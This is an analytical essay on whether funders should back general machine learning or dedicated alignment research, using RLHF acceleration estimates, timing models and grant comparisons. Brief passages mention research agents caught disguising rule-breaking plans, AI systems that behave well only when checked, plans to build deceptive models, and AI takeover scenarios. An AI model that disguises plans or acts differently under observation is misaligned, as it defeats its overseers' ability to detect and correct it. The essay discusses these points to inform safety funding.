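Alignment research can speed up capabilities too, and the best-documented argument about this concerns RLHF. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to solve alignment. By 2023 the technique was part of ChatGPT, and some people in the field thought the work had done more harm than good.

When Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical. They therefore took little interest in its deeper problems, such as the risk that people reward behavior that only looks good. He hoped that a working version would persuade others to study these problems and try to fix them.

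*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that this succeeded. Researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and it is hard to interest anyone in the flaws of a method that doesn't exist. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also need a system that learns from costly human judgments, so they build directly on RLHF.

He thought the harm was small. In his view, companies could have got similar results by training models to imitate good examples, and somebody else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers in general to contribute little to capabilities, since they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

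In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He thought the work had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10.

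His main critic in the replies thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, mostly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would soon have noticed anyway.

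Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Once the critic explained that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of AI investment, Christiano accepted the figure. He estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he estimated one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic expected more of the new money to go directly toward AGI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

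The two sides also argued over how much RLHF improved the product. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on examples of good answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that showed real but modest differences, though the models may have had different training data, which makes the comparison less reliable. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly toward users that he called it "economically unviable". He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

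It is also unclear whether someone else would have developed RLHF soon. The critic said that Anthropic was the only other company with a working RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have done something equally good without his work. The critic replied that the team's leader was also concerned about safety, so the example couldn't show what people without that concern would have done.

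Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by improving capabilities. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes something happen sooner. If RLHF came early, so did its benefits and harms, and someone has to compare them. He was right about that, but nobody in the discussion tried to measure the benefits.

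Christiano conceded a good argument against the work, which is that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and done something more useful with models the size of GPT-3. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with models that small. Debate and similar techniques needed models about 100 times as large as he had expected before they became interesting. This reduces the benefit of developing RLHF early without changing the harm.

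### Putting a price on lost time

Christiano and his critic both estimated how many weeks funding brings AGI forward, and their estimates can be used in the formula for the acceleration cost. If $10 billion in one year brings AGI forward by up to a week, as Christiano estimated, and the effect is proportional to funding, a $1 million grant brings it forward by up to about a minute. The critic's figures give 8 to 16 minutes.

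The funders' totals for AI safety are about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, or roughly $1,100 and $3,500 a minute. With the invented relevance share of 0.36 percent, $1 million of general research does as much for alignment as $3,600 of dedicated work. The table shows what is left after subtracting the cost.

| Time brought forward by a $1 million grant | Net return at the 2025 rate of safety funding | Net return at the 2026 rate |
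|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| 1 minute | $2,500 | $100 |
| 12 minutes | −$9,400 | −$38,600 |

This is only an illustration. The totals include policy work but leave out companies' safety spending. A university grant also wouldn't start a race between Google and Microsoft, and a dollar of academic research might speed up AI much more or much less than the average dollar of investment. Still, whether general research helps or harms could depend on a delay or acceleration too short to detect.

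The result is much less fragile if a funder can pick out relevant research. With a relevance share of 20 percent, $1 million of general research is worth $200,000 of dedicated work, more than the cost in every row. Even bringing the risks forward by 12 minutes, at the 2026 rate, would cancel only about 4 percent of the benefit of dedicated alignment research.

The harm from bringing AGI forward also changes over time. As alignment research grows, each minute lost before AGI takes away more research. But as AI investment grows, the same grant becomes a smaller part of the total and probably brings AGI forward by less.

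Successful alignment research can bring the risks forward by much more than an average grant does. At the 2026 rate of funding, losing the four days in Christiano's guess would mean losing about $20 million of safety work. If half of the critic's 8 to 16 weeks were due to RLHF, the loss would be about $140 million to $285 million. RLHF could well have been worth a loss of $20 million, given how much later research builds on it. The higher figures are harder to justify, especially if companies would have developed RLHF a year or two later.

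Other alignment research raises the same question. Christiano planned to help researchers study deception by building small models that deceive their trainers. One commenter objected that the most realistic examples would need some of the same abilities that make future systems dangerous, so creating them could advance those abilities.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work also speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He worries less about systems escaping control than about what people could do with them, such as designing a pandemic virus. Alignment makes powerful systems easier to sell, but other people can remove the safeguards or build versions without them. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right,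 faster progress brings forward dangers that would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

### Will companies pay for alignment themselves?

Garfinkel sees his house-cleaning robot example as good news, because companies can't deploy certain capable systems until they have paid for some alignment research. But if companies will pay for this research anyway, a grant for it adds little. And if poor alignment keeps a product off the market, solving the problem removes that obstacle to its release. Research that makes existing products behave better may therefore have the least benefit of any alignment research and bring the risks forward the most.

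One objection is that methods good enough for weak systems may fail on strong ones. A system might seem aligned throughout its training and turn out to be misaligned only once it is too powerful to correct. When someone raised this with Garfinkel, he replied that a system's goals and abilities develop together, so engineers would notice a robot's bad goals before it had learned to open a door, let alone take over the world. He argued that a catastrophe would require promising methods to produce murderous systems and everyone to miss the problem in the many weaker systems that came first. He doubted either would happen, though he said his view depended on progress being fairly gradual.

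Part of his forecast has held up. He expected failed or harmless attempts at deception to appear before any dangerous ones, and Chen and colleagues caught a few research agents trying to disguise plans that broke the rules. But a company that notices such deception while under pressure to release a product may choose the easiest fix that stops the visible failures, and a system that behaves well only when someone is checking would meet that standard.

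The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* raises the related concern that AI companies may choose alignment methods poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe because their products have to sell and avoid legal liability. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech expected the commercial incentive to grow as systems became more capable, but he admitted that it might not grow enough to cover the worst risks. The prospect of losing customers gives a company a reason to fix a rude chatbot, but liability is a poor safeguard against human extinction because no company could pay damages for it.

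### Is faster progress harmful at all?

Some people reject the assumption that bringing AI forward makes it more dangerous. Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, because they can't study realistic deception and reward hacking before then. If he is right, the early years matter much less for safety than the last few. Reaching those last few years sooner would do little harm, as long as it didn't also shorten the period in which the best work gets done.

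He also worries about what he calls an overhang. If people hold back improvements, AI systems will seem less capable than they could be, and progress will be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once somebody realizes how much is possible. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He thinks effects like these would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a slowdown.

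One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush after the delay. The commenter accepted that advanced AI might help with alignment research, but pointed out that it would help reckless developers too, and that the more capable a system is, the less one should trust it. An overhang is a problem only if someone eventually rushes to use it. A single funder who declines to support a research project can't prevent that, but governments or a few large companies acting together might.

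Christiano's argument also applies less clearly to general machine learning research than to RLHF. He would rather that the first training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers already spending that much have less room to scale up suddenly. But much general research lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability by making training more efficient. A funder who shares his concern about sudden jumps could reasonably welcome more investment in large models but have doubts about funding research that makes them cheaper.

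## How should a funder divide money between the two as time passes?

A funder who has estimated the net return in each field still has to decide how much to give each one, and whether to give it now or later. Economists have a simple rule for the first decision. The second is harder because research takes years to become useful and nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

### Equal marginal returns

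A funder should give each dollar to whichever field currently has the higher marginal return. If returns diminish, that field's lead shrinks as the funder spends more on it. Once the two marginal returns are equal, the funder should divide any further money so that they stay equal. If the budget runs out before then, the whole budget should go to the field that started ahead.

In the invented example from the start, alignment had received $10 million and the next million bought 4 units of progress, while general research had received $1 billion and the next million bought 0.1 units. If returns are logarithmic, alignment spending has to grow 40-fold, to $400 million, before its marginal return falls to 0.1. The funder should therefore give alignment $390 million before giving general research anything. After that, about 29 cents of each dollar should go to alignment and 71 cents to general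 research, because the marginal returns stay equal only if both totals grow by the same percentage. Under a square-root law, alignment would get the first $15.99 billion.

Few donors have enough money to reach that point. For someone with $1 million, returns hardly change between the first dollar and the last, so dividing the money means giving part of it to the worse field. This holds even if the funder is unsure which field is better, since they can still compare expected returns. A small grant to the field that looks worse makes sense mainly if it will teach the funder something, such as whether a department's results ever reach alignment researchers.

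The best division also depends on what other donors do. Suppose a large foundation keeps the returns to the two fields equal by funding whichever is short of money. If a small donor gives $1 million to alignment, the foundation can give alignment $1 million less and general research $1 million more. The final division is then the same whichever field the small donor chooses.

The rule also requires a common unit. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before it was published, uses the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. One of its thresholds divides all the money donors have by the total risk, as if spending everything would eliminate that risk. With $3 billion to $15 billion available and a risk of 7 to 30 percent, the average is about $5.4 million per basis point. Any grant that reduces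 risk for less than that per basis point is a very good one.

The most that donors can pay to reduce risk by one basis point rises as they get richer. For instance, $9 billion spread over a risk of 18 percent comes to $5 million per basis point. If the money tripled and the risk stayed the same, donors could pay $15 million. A machine learning grant that is too expensive today could therefore become worth funding later, once the better alignment projects are funded, provided the grant does more good than harm.

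NunoSempere also estimates the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point through technical safety research. One input is a guess that the whole AI safety community has reduced this risk by between 0.01 and 2 percent. The resulting estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, which is far too wide to rank two fields. It is more useful for rejecting grants that are far too expensive.

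### When is research worth most?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether people should work on distant risks immediately or wait. One reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, is that more distant threats are harder to foresee, so early research may address the wrong problem. Another is that mainstream AI researchers might do the same work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

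Other work is worth more when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out soon. Training is better at the start of a career because there is more time to use the skills. Recruiting can compound, since some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of this work could easily produce a hundred hours of labor later.

Another possible reason to start early, which he was less sure about, is that some research has to happen in sequence. A hundred researchers can't do in one year what ten could do in ten years if each stage depends on the one before. But the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

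Ord concluded that people should focus first on growth, training and choosing a direction, and move to direct research in later decades. This somewhat supports funding general machine learning research early. A doctoral student who learns to run good experiments can apply that skill to whatever problem turns out to matter, whereas a paper on one proposed danger may become irrelevant. But the skill contributes to alignment only if the student, or someone who uses the student's results, eventually works on it. Recruiting people directly into alignment keeps most of this flexibility and avoids that uncertainty.

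Ord's advice also depended on having plenty of time. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed and many forecasts have moved earlier, so by Ord's reasoning, a larger share of the money should now go to direct research.

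Nearsightedness may also have been a smaller problem than people feared. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gave the example of researchers who spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to use a completely different design. A decade later, the most capable systems are still deep neural networks, so early work on understanding them was not wasted.

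### Preparing for early or late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned these considerations into two small models. Both compare safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. The first model counts only the direct value of the work:

value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = (P_early ÷ P_late) × (N_early ÷ N_late) × (R_late ÷ R_early)

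- P is the probability that AI arrives in that period.
- N is how relevant present-day work will be, which allows for nearsightedness.
- R is the total work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution.

The last ratio is upside down because returns are logarithmic, which favors the problem that will receive less work.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone increases the total done so far by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so R drops out. What matters instead is H, the amount of work done already, because a small total is easier to raise by 1 percent:

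value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = (P_early ÷ P_late) × (H_late ÷ H_early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
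| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI in the first model (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early AI is much less likely. In the second model, it is about two-thirds as valuable (0.22 × 3 = 0.66). Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

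The individual estimates are so uncertain that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest ones and 153 with the highest. He therefore drew modest conclusions, mainly that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude and that people should probably pay more attention to early AI than they did.

The case for preparing for early AI looks stronger with today's forecasts. In 2015, "early" meant before about 2035. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other medians stayed the same, the first model would give 15 and the second would give 3, so both would favor preparing for early AI.

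This affects the choice between the two fields because a dedicated alignment group can produce something useful within a couple of years, while most of the benefit of general research comes later. The second model gives more weight to growth in work on the safety problem, which a larger machine learning field produces only indirectly, so the model supports general research less than it might seem to.

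Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a different case for funders in its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note considers how much good a person could do in each of three scenarios, in which AI systems can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

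Forethought thinks that, to prevent AI systems from seizing power, experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earliest scenario, while funders should aim closer to 2035. Money takes time to use well, because people have to found organizations and train staff before they can spend it. Forethought expects outreach to students, for example, to be worth much less if the deadline is 2027. A slower transition would also give funders longer to pay for large amounts of AI labor.

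The note also accounts for how well the future would go if AI did not take over. Its two estimators thought that such a future would be worth 1.3 and 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, partly because a sudden transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. So someone who could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought calls the research rough and says the estimates might have come out differently on another day.

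The argument about slow spending is strongest for funders with billions of dollars to spend. A donor with $1 million can give it to a group that already has staff and a list of experiments, so the 2035 scenario has less of an advantage. For the largest funders, the argument is a good reason to keep paying for training, but a weaker reason to pay for general machine learning degrees, because these funders can train alignment researchers instead.

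### How fast to spend

Funders can also invest their money and spend it later. A numerical model from 2022 treats all the money available for AI safety as the budget of a single funder, who starts with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research, spends some on influence over AI developers and invests the rest. With the central inputs, the stock of research changes each year according to:

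yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research so far

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling one year's spending produces only 23 percent more research that year, the same rate of diminishing returns that Karnofsky guessed. A funder who waits and then spends everything at once therefore gets less research for the money. The second term reflects an assumption that 3 percent of past research becomes useless each year.

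The chance of a good outcome depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up by the time AGI arrives. This relationship follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation raises the chance a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of a good outcome, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

With a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan was to spend roughly 25 to 35 percent of the money each year in the 2020s, depending on how difficult the problem was. With a median of 2040, it was to spend about 8 to 18 percent, and with 2050, about 5 to 15 percent. Actual spending at the time was probably no more than 3 percent. When the modelers allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best simple plan was more cautious, at about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterward.

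An economist who reviewed the model supported the general approach but thought its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of saving money for the last months before AGI seemed to depend on whether the user entered amounts in dollars or millions of dollars. One of the modelers replied that the main results assumed no spending in those months. The reviewer also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the money has to predict how others will respond, which makes the calculation a game theory problem.

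Another reader thought raising spending so sharply would be a terrible idea, because it could give donors a reputation for waste or fund harmful projects. The model assumes an endless supply of worthwhile projects, each a little less valuable than the last. The estimate of available money also included part of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

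The model leaves out research the funder didn't pay for, including relevant work at universities, which is a more serious problem for the choice between general and alignment research. The modelers thought this omission was probably the model's biggest weakness. It does no harm if outsiders contribute little, but if they contribute a great deal, the funder's own spending hardly matters. A funder can use the model to help decide how quickly to spend, but not to choose between funding a machine learning department and an alignment group.

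### Why early AI reduces the value of general research most

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely, and even one person's range can cover decades. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting it soon, gave a median of 2030 for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for a somewhat different milestone, the automation of all remote work.

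A doctoral student who starts a five-year degree in the fall of 2026 will finish in 2031, after Kokotajlo's median date. Someone then has to notice and adapt any results that are useful for alignment. Eight years passed, for example, between TAMER and the 2017 work on RLHF. An alignment group can skip most of this delay because it chooses its questions for their relevance.

The cost of a delay is easy to estimate if AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't arrived already:

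chance that results come in time = 0.5^(delay ÷ median wait for AI)

| Delay before results help | Median wait of 5 years | Median wait of 15 years | Median wait of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 76% | 91% | 95% |
| 3 years | 66% | 87% | 93% |
| 8 years | 33% | 69% | 83% |

If the median wait for AI falls from 15 years to 5, research with a two-year delay loses 17 percent of its value, while research with an eight-year delay loses 52 percent. General research therefore loses value relative to alignment research as AI gets closer, even if nothing else about either field changes.

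If AGI takes decades to arrive, this could partly reverse, because some research will be obsolete by then. The people who built the 2022 spending model guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of that time would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. General skills should stay useful longer than a fix for one model's faults. But a funder who worries about obsolescence can also pay for alignment theory or for training alignment researchers.

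Ord told Wiblin in August 2026 that work that prepares for early AI has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but that people should still have a balanced mix of approaches. The balance needs to exist across the whole field, so a small donor who thinks others are already doing enough to prepare for early AI can reasonably give everything to slower work, and the reverse is equally reasonable.

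### Three ways to spend $1 million

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on doctoral students in general machine learning, on a dedicated alignment group, or on paying established academics to switch to alignment questions. The next table gives one set of assumptions. The figures are invented except where noted.

| | General doctoral students | Alignment group | Academics who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
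| Cost of a year's work | $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Years of work | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Relevance share | 3% | 100% | 50% |
| Delay before results help | 8 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Chance that the grant makes a difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Time by which the work brings AGI forward | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |

The group's cost per year is at the top of the $70,000 to $150,000 range that NunoSempere assumes for safety researchers. A year of an academic's time costs less because the university keeps paying part of the salary.

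The students' 3 percent is mostly the value of their later careers. The grant supports two students for five years each. Each has a 5 percent chance of then spending five years on alignment instead of something else, which adds an average of half a year of alignment work between them. Another funder has to pay for that work, so only half of it counts toward the grant's value. The research the students do during the grant adds a little more, at the 0.36 percent relevance share used earlier.

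The formula is:

value = (years of work × relevance share − acceleration cost) × chance that the grant makes a difference × chance that results come in time

At the funding rate expected for 2026, the acceleration cost is about $3,500 a minute, or 0.023 years of a dedicated researcher's work. The results below are in the same unit. The first row uses a median wait of 15 years, and each later row changes one assumption.

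| Assumption | General doctoral students | Alignment group | Academics who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 3.03 | 2.17 |
| Median wait for AI is 5 years | 0.05 | 2.52 | 1.64 |
| Median wait for AI is 30 years | 0.11 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| Every grant brings AGI forward by 16 minutes | −0.03 | 2.87 | 2.01 |
| Students' relevance share is 20% | 0.68 | 3.03 | 2.17 |
| Academics' relevance share is 20% | 0.10 | 3.03 | 0.86 |
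| Alignment group is 80% likely to find the money elsewhere | 0.10 | 1.21 | 2.17 |

The general students come last in every row. They would need a relevance share of about 63 percent to overtake the academics and 88 percent to overtake the group, and at those levels they would effectively be alignment students. With a median wait of five years, even students who worked only on alignment would just match the academics and would still fall behind the group, because their results would come too late.

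The choice between the group and the academics is much closer. The academics come first if their relevance share is above 70 percent, or if the chance that the grant makes a difference to the group is below 36 percent. Alignment funding is growing quickly, so for a well-known group that chance may already be below 36 percent. A funder could learn more by asking the group about its other funding offers than by refining estimates of how fast returns fall.

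Delay can also change the ranking. If the academics' relevance share were 80 percent, they would rank first as long as their results took less than about six years. With a median wait of five years, that limit falls to just over three years. An academic who needs two years to learn a new subject and two more to publish would exceed it.

The students' grant becomes harmful if it brings AGI forward by more than about 13 minutes, which is within the 8 to 16 minutes implied by the critic of Christiano's RLHF work. The alignment group carries the same risk if its research makes AI products easier to sell. Funding the group would do less good than funding the academics if the group brought AGI forward by about 80 minutes and the academics brought it forward by one minute. Christiano guessed that his own work, which was on a much larger scale than this grant, brought AGI forward by a few days.

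If each established academic also persuaded one existing student to switch, at no extra cost and with the same relevance share, the academics' total would double to about 4.3 years and they would easily come first. But if only a quarter of the academics changed their research, instead of half, the total would fall back to about 2.2 years. The funder's main task with this kind of grant is to find out whether an academic will do different research or only describe the same research differently.

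These figures are for the next $1 million, and the ranking can change as the funder spends more. If returns to dedicated groups are logarithmic, their advantage over the academics disappears once total spending on the groups has grown by 40 percent, which might take less than a year at present rates of growth. Spending would have to grow about 32-fold before their advantage over general students disappeared. This assumes that the academics work on different problems from the groups. If the two are substitutes, their returns fall together and the groups keep their advantage.

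### What funders have paid for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran an early test of the third option. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that in 2015 the institute received almost 300 proposals for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial and recommended 37 teams for funding. The teams were to share about $7 million over three years, or about $190,000 each. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) described the program as the first of its kind. At the time, the whole AI safety field was spending about $3.3 million a year.

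The program required applicants to propose work on the institute's subject, so it was not general funding for computer science departments. The subject included law, policy and economics as well as technical research. Recipients included people who already had posts, students and reputations, such as Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says the institute planned to award about $6 million in this round, the first part of a $10 million program funded by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which is close to the difference between the round's planned and final totals, so its money probably paid for projects that had narrowly missed out. Funding such projects is a practical way to apply the rule about marginal returns, because a donor can read the next few proposals on the list instead of estimating the return to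 the whole field.

Kumar reports that one of the recommended grants was $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, including diminishing returns and uncertainty about when AI would arrive. A colleague, Max Dalton, built a model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model suited technical research better than strategy, where it is harder to tell whether the work has helped.

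Open Philanthropy also estimated the value of funding research in general. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, calculated that the economic benefit of an average extra dollar of research and development across all fields was worth 45 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On the same scale, giving the dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year was worth 100 times as much, and the foundation's minimum for grants in global health and wellbeing was about 1,000 times.

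A comparison based on alignment leaves out these economic benefits. Even a funder who counted them would seem to have little reason to fund general research indiscriminately, though Davidson noted that the best projects could do much better than average. He also thought returns were plausibly much higher in the past, when the world spent less on research.

His estimate leaves out possible harm from research, including a higher risk of global catastrophe. He considered whether research today might bring forward a technology, such as advanced AI, that would speed up all later research and so make the economic return much higher. If so, though, Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case for reducing the long-term risks of advanced AI than for getting it sooner.

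The foundation's later spending on AI safety, under the name Coefficient Giving, fits that reasoning. The UK's Alignment Project and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program pay for work on a stated problem, so they can fund a university researcher without supporting the rest of the department.

Public science agencies fund machine learning for many reasons besides alignment, but they could help alignment by dividing their existing budgets differently. For example, under the first set of assumptions above, moving $5 million from general doctoral students to academics willing to switch to alignment questions would add the equivalent of about ten years of a dedicated researcher's work.
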